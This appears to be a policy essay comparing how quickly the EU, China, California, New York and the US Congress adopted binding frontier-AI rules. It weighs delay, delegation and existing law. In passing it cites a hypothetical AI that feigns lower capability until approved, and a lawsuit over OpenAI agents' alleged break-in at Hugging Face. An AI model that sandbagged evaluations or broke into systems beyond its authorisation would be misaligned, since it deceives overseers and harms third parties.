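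Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 commitments and has since advised Anthropic, told Sanger that Biden's officials had known promises would not be enough, which was why the executive order followed. He thought the need for government action was even clearer in 2026. The case for relying on promises has become weaker. In 2023, nobody knew how well the companies' own safeguards would work, and it was reasonable to spend a few months finding out. By September 2026, the companies themselves had reported repeated failures, most of which were discovered only afterwards. The accord nevertheless relies on them to monitor themselves again, and does not restore the duty to report to the government that Trump abolished on his first day.

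## How long binding laws took

A company can sign a promise in weeks, while a law usually takes years. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem. Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and law, stated it as a general rule in 2009, writing that technology changes exponentially but social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. For frontier AI, this becomes an objection to the case for urgent regulation, because there is little point in hurrying to write binding rules if they always arrive too late.

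Five sets of rules allow a rough test. The figures in brackets are months since the first official draft.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duty | First power to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as a whole | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 (37) | 2 February 2025 (45) | 2 August 2025 (51) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 (37) | 2 August 2025 (51) | 2 August 2026 (63) |
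| China's measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 (3) | 15 August 2023 (4) | 15 August 2023 (4) |
| California's SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 (8) | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 (9) | 1 January 2026 (12) | 1 January 2026 (12) |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 (9), amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 (22) | 1 January 2027 (22) |

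Suppose a legislature had introduced a bill on 25 July 2023, the day Amodei told the Senate that AI might give serious help with biological weapons in two to three years. The first duty would have applied that November on China's timetable and in May 2025 on New York's, two months before the start of the period Amodei gave. California's SB 53 took 12 months, but it replaced a failed bill, SB 1047. Counting from SB 1047, California took 23 months, so the first duty would have applied in June 2025. On the European timetable for general-purpose models, the first duties would have applied in October 2027, more than a year after Amodei's period ended, and the regulator could not have fined anyone until October 2028.

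The pacing problem is therefore not inevitable. Two American states took a little under two years to pass binding laws, which would have been just in time, though their rules were much weaker than the licensing Altman had proposed.

Legislators also chose much of the delay. In the European Union, 26 of the 63 months fell between the adoption of the AI Act and the date its regulator could first fine the developer of a general-purpose model. In New York, more than half of the 22 months come after the governor's first signature. A legislature in a hurry can shorten these periods, though companies need time to comply and regulators need time to hire staff.

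### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit assessment. General-purpose models, which have many uses, had no obvious place in this scheme. The member states' version of December 2022 mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later.

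The European Parliament added substantive duties for creators of foundation models in the spring of 2023. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, by Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, described the new draft. A model's creator would have to tell regulators how it had trained the model, what the model could do and how it was reducing the risks before a European company could build a product on it. Critics warned that American developers might refuse to comply, which would cut European companies off from the best models.

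France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped this part of the law. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, they circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued, as IBM did, that the risk lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

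After three days of talks in December, negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation and a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law identifies mainly by training compute, must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

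The Parliament's draft and the political agreement were only seven months apart. European legislators had fitted a new technology into a half-finished law, which suggests that law can adapt. But they could do it so quickly because a bill was already in progress, an advantage that a government starting from nothing in May 2023 would not have had.

The law's rules on high-risk uses took longer. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would need to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package and fast-tracked them to beat the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls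 them the first formal changes to the Act.

The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq. That is more than six and a half years after the original proposal. The European Union passed the postponement in only eight months, so it can evidently legislate quickly when a deadline forces it to.

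The deadlines for general-purpose models did not change. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, warned its members not to mistake the postponement for a general slowdown, because the Commission's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and punish on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's rules about models took effect before its requirements for accuracy and human oversight in particular uses, even though it added the model rules later. This is a problem for IBM's argument that governments should regulate uses instead of models. To regulate uses, someone has to write standards for what accuracy or human oversight means in a hospital, a bank and a police station. The rules about models also cover far fewer companies.

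### China's four months

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and invited comments for a month. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public two weeks later, after receiving approval.

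China's political system explains part of this speed. The regulator wrote the measures as administrative rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so it did not need a vote in the legislature. No opposition party could block them, and companies had little prospect of overturning them in court. The regulator also had templates. It had adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, and its rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, had taken effect in January 2023.

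The measures were also narrower than the AI Act. They mainly concern the output of public chatbots. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained training data and label some generated content. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China are exempt, so the measures would not have covered a dangerous model used only inside a company. They contain no test for whether a model can help make a weapon or escape human control.

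Even at this speed, the regulator changed important points. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The regulator also dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. It called the measures "interim", which made it easier to issue them before it was sure of the details.

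China has been much slower with a general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, but China had not passed it by late 2026. The four months show how fast a government can act when it already has the legal powers and wants to solve a familiar problem. They are a poor guide to how long a country needs to pass a new law on catastrophic risk.

### California and New York

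State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic objected to an early version but decided after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

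California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said he did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting. In June 2025, a group of experts he had appointed recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

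Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing power. He added the experts' main ideas in July 2025, and Newsom signed the bill in September. Large developers now have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They do not have to hire an auditor or be able to shut their models down.

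The veto delayed binding duties by about a year. More companies accepted the law that followed, SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it, but it requires less than the vetoed bill. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law may still matter because investors, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with its published plan.

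New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after members introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Both chambers had passed the amendment by 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

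The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also added an office in the state's financial services department that can write further rules, which could make the New York law stronger in the long run because officials will not need a new statute for every technical change.

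In both states, the legislature quickly passed an ambitious bill, and the governor's objections then led to a milder one. Both states spent much of the time deciding how strict to be, which would have taken time even if AI had stopped improving.

### Why Congress passed nothing

The US Congress held prominent hearings on frontier AI before either state had a bill, but by December 2026 it had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Durbin came close to predicting this in May 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he admitted that the Senate was built to "slow things down" and warned that Congress would have to scramble to keep up with innovation.

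Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to speed up legislation. In September 2023, he invited technology executives and their critics to the first of nine closed-door forums for senators. He wanted a bipartisan law within a year that both encouraged AI and reduced its biggest risks, a goal that Associated Press' *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum* described as "potentially impossible".

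Eight months later, Schumer and three other senators produced a 33-page report instead of a bill. They recommended at least $32 billion in emergency spending over three years to develop AI and build safeguards, Jalonick (2024) reported in *Senators urge $32 billion in emergency spending on AI*. But they left any rules for companies to the usual committees.

Congress's committee system is one reason for the lack of progress. AI affects defence, energy, medicine, finance and communications, and a different committee handles each. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The two representatives split it up, and 11 bills cleared the House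 Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Several senators have proposed a single committee for AI. According to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Senator Ben Ray Luján wrote that the problem was that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", rather than a lack of interest. But the heads of existing committees would lose influence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the proposal to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Ted Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee made no sense.

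The dispute over state laws has been even harder to settle. Technology companies want one national standard that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that banned enforcement of state AI regulations for ten years without creating comparable federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to include pre-emption in the annual defence bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

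The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and have licensed independent auditors check every six months that they followed them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) called the draft the Republicans' most viable route to federal AI rules before the midterm elections.

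Delay makes such a trade harder, because every new state law gives somebody something to lose. Saxena reports that the draft would have brought frontier safety laws in three states, including Illinois, under federal control. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets," said Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

These obstacles remained even as alarm about AI grew. After Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI, while Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, warned that emergency legislation would make the US lose the race to China. Johnson also said the companies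 did not need the government to tell them to slow down, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

The Democrats then won both chambers in November. They will still need Republican help from January, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and the Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and, if every representative votes, 290 members of the House. The Democrats have at least 259 House seats. Trump has repeatedly said that little regulation is necessary.

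Democrats and Republicans have moved closer on the subject. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz, who in 2025 invited Altman to condemn advance approval of AI models, said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. But when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) surveyed the proposals on 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on pre-emption or on which ideas should go into a final bill. By then Trahan was rewriting the frontier safety bill so it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, Lau and colleagues note.

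Congress can move quickly when its members agree. In 2024, it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States, 50 days after members introduced the bill. In 2025, it made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Enforcement can still be delayed after a law passes, as it was when Trump repeatedly postponed the TikTok ban. On frontier AI, the main obstacle was disagreement over what to require and who should require it, which faster procedures would have done little to resolve.

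### The case for waiting

Lee argued in May 2023 that Congress had learned the wrong lesson from social media. Senators kept saying they had acted too late. Lee doubted they could have foreseen the effects on teenagers' mental health or political division 10 or 20 years earlier, and pointed out that nobody agreed on the solution even in 2023. He thought generative AI's problems would be even harder to predict because the technology was changing so fast. He suggested waiting a year or two before passing a major law.

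Lee also thought that the proposed laws did not match the fears behind them. Altman was worried about human extinction, but safety tests like those for medicines might not help against a system clever enough to pretend to be less capable until the government approved it. A law requiring a licence to generate political speech would probably violate the First Amendment. These are good reasons to be careful about what a law requires, though the First Amendment objection hardly applies to testing whether a system can help with biological weapons.

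Going by the dates in the table, a Congress that waited two years and then moved at New York's or California's pace would have had its first duties take effect in the spring of 2027, after the end of the period Amodei had warned about. Lee's proposal works only if a government uses the wait to prepare. He suggested more funding for research on AI's harms and a new agency to investigate whether infrastructure such as power plants and pipelines was properly protected from hackers. The agency looks like an especially good idea after 2026, when AI models proved very capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. Congress waited far longer than two years without creating such an agency.

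Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, usually argues for less government, but he thought existing federal agencies could handle most AI regulation. At a Brookings Institution webinar in September 2023, he said the federal government had 434 agencies and 2.2 million employees. The Food and Drug Administration already regulated AI in medical devices, the highway safety agency dealt with driverless cars, and the Federal Trade Commission was warning companies not to lie about what their AI could do. He wanted officials to regulate harmful outcomes rather than the design of models.

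IBM also preferred regulation by existing agencies, although Montgomery had conceded to the Senate that they lacked resources and powers. She told Senator Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency as well.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, accepted much of Thierer's argument at the webinar. She agreed that the government already had useful tools and that it was too early to jump to licensing. Her main objection was that officials could not see what was happening. University researchers could not reproduce or test the largest models, and companies no longer disclosed how they had built them. She also objected that no existing agency was responsible for AI systems that act on their own in markets. She therefore wanted developers to register their largest models with a national agency, which could grow into a full regulator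 if necessary.

This is the best answer to the case for waiting, because a government that cannot see what the companies are doing will learn little in the meantime. Thierer did not oppose transparency. He predicted that the debate would probably settle on it, and he was largely right. California and New York passed disclosure laws, and even the European rules for general-purpose models rely heavily on documentation and reports.

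### Principles first, details later

If detailed rules go out of date, a legislature can impose a broad duty and let somebody else fill in the details. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for frontier AI. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test a model for specific dangerous abilities with a specific procedure. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear exactly what companies must do, but they can become obsolete and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but companies may not know whether they are complying, and regulators have to work harder to prove violations.

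Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' skills. Lawmakers could add more detailed rules as everyone learned what worked. They stated the assumptions behind this advice, including that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but have different interests from the public, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

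California's law follows the first part of this advice closely. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks but lets each write its own plan. It is much weaker on close supervision, since no state agency has to judge whether a plan is good enough. Without a competent regulator, each company decides for itself what a broad principle requires. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have dealt with this through its auditors and by giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years.

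Delegation also makes mistakes easier to correct, because a regulator can usually amend its own rules, while a bad law can be repaired only by another act of Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, told the Brookings audience that he had spent more than two years working out a bill on facial recognition alone. Congress could not do that for every harmful use of AI. Lieu added that members were busy at the time trying to avoid a government shutdown.

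The Supreme Court made this approach riskier in June 2024, when it ended the practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A company that dislikes an AI regulator's interpretation of "safe" now has a better chance of persuading a judge to replace it. Congress can reduce this risk by stating which decisions the agency may make, but its members would then have to agree on details they had hoped to avoid.

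Review clauses are another way to keep a law current. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the Act's compute threshold without a new law and requires regular evaluations of the whole Act. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. These clauses don't end existing duties if politicians fail to act.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft went further with a sunset clause. Its auditing and transparency duties and its ban on certain state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A sunset protects the public from a bad rule that nobody can repeal, but it would also let companies escape a good rule by preventing a vote on renewal. Preventing a vote has not been difficult, since Congress failed for more than three years to pass its first frontier AI law. It would be safer to require a review every three years and keep the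 rules in force in the meantime.

### What existing law could do

Thierer's alternative was seriously tested in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

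The FTC used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed the companies, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

None of these officials had to wait for a new law. California filed its case about four months after the break-in, roughly as long as China took to put its measures into force. But a court may take years to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and by then the models involved will be obsolete. A judgment would also settle only OpenAI's liability for these events, so other developers would have to guess what it meant for them.

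The investigations also support Hadfield's point about visibility. The FTC had to demand records of safety incidents because no federal law required companies to report them. A reporting duty would let officials find problems sooner and address them under existing law. Published safety plans would also give the FTC precise promises to enforce.

Existing law can also give officials too much freedom. The Commerce Department's unexplained export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came fast enough to keep up with the technology, but no company could have known in advance how to avoid them. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued soon afterwards that the episode showed the need to address the national security risks of frontier AI transparently and with democratic legitimacy. It considered the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it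 as written. It wanted a similar law that overrode fewer state rules and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.
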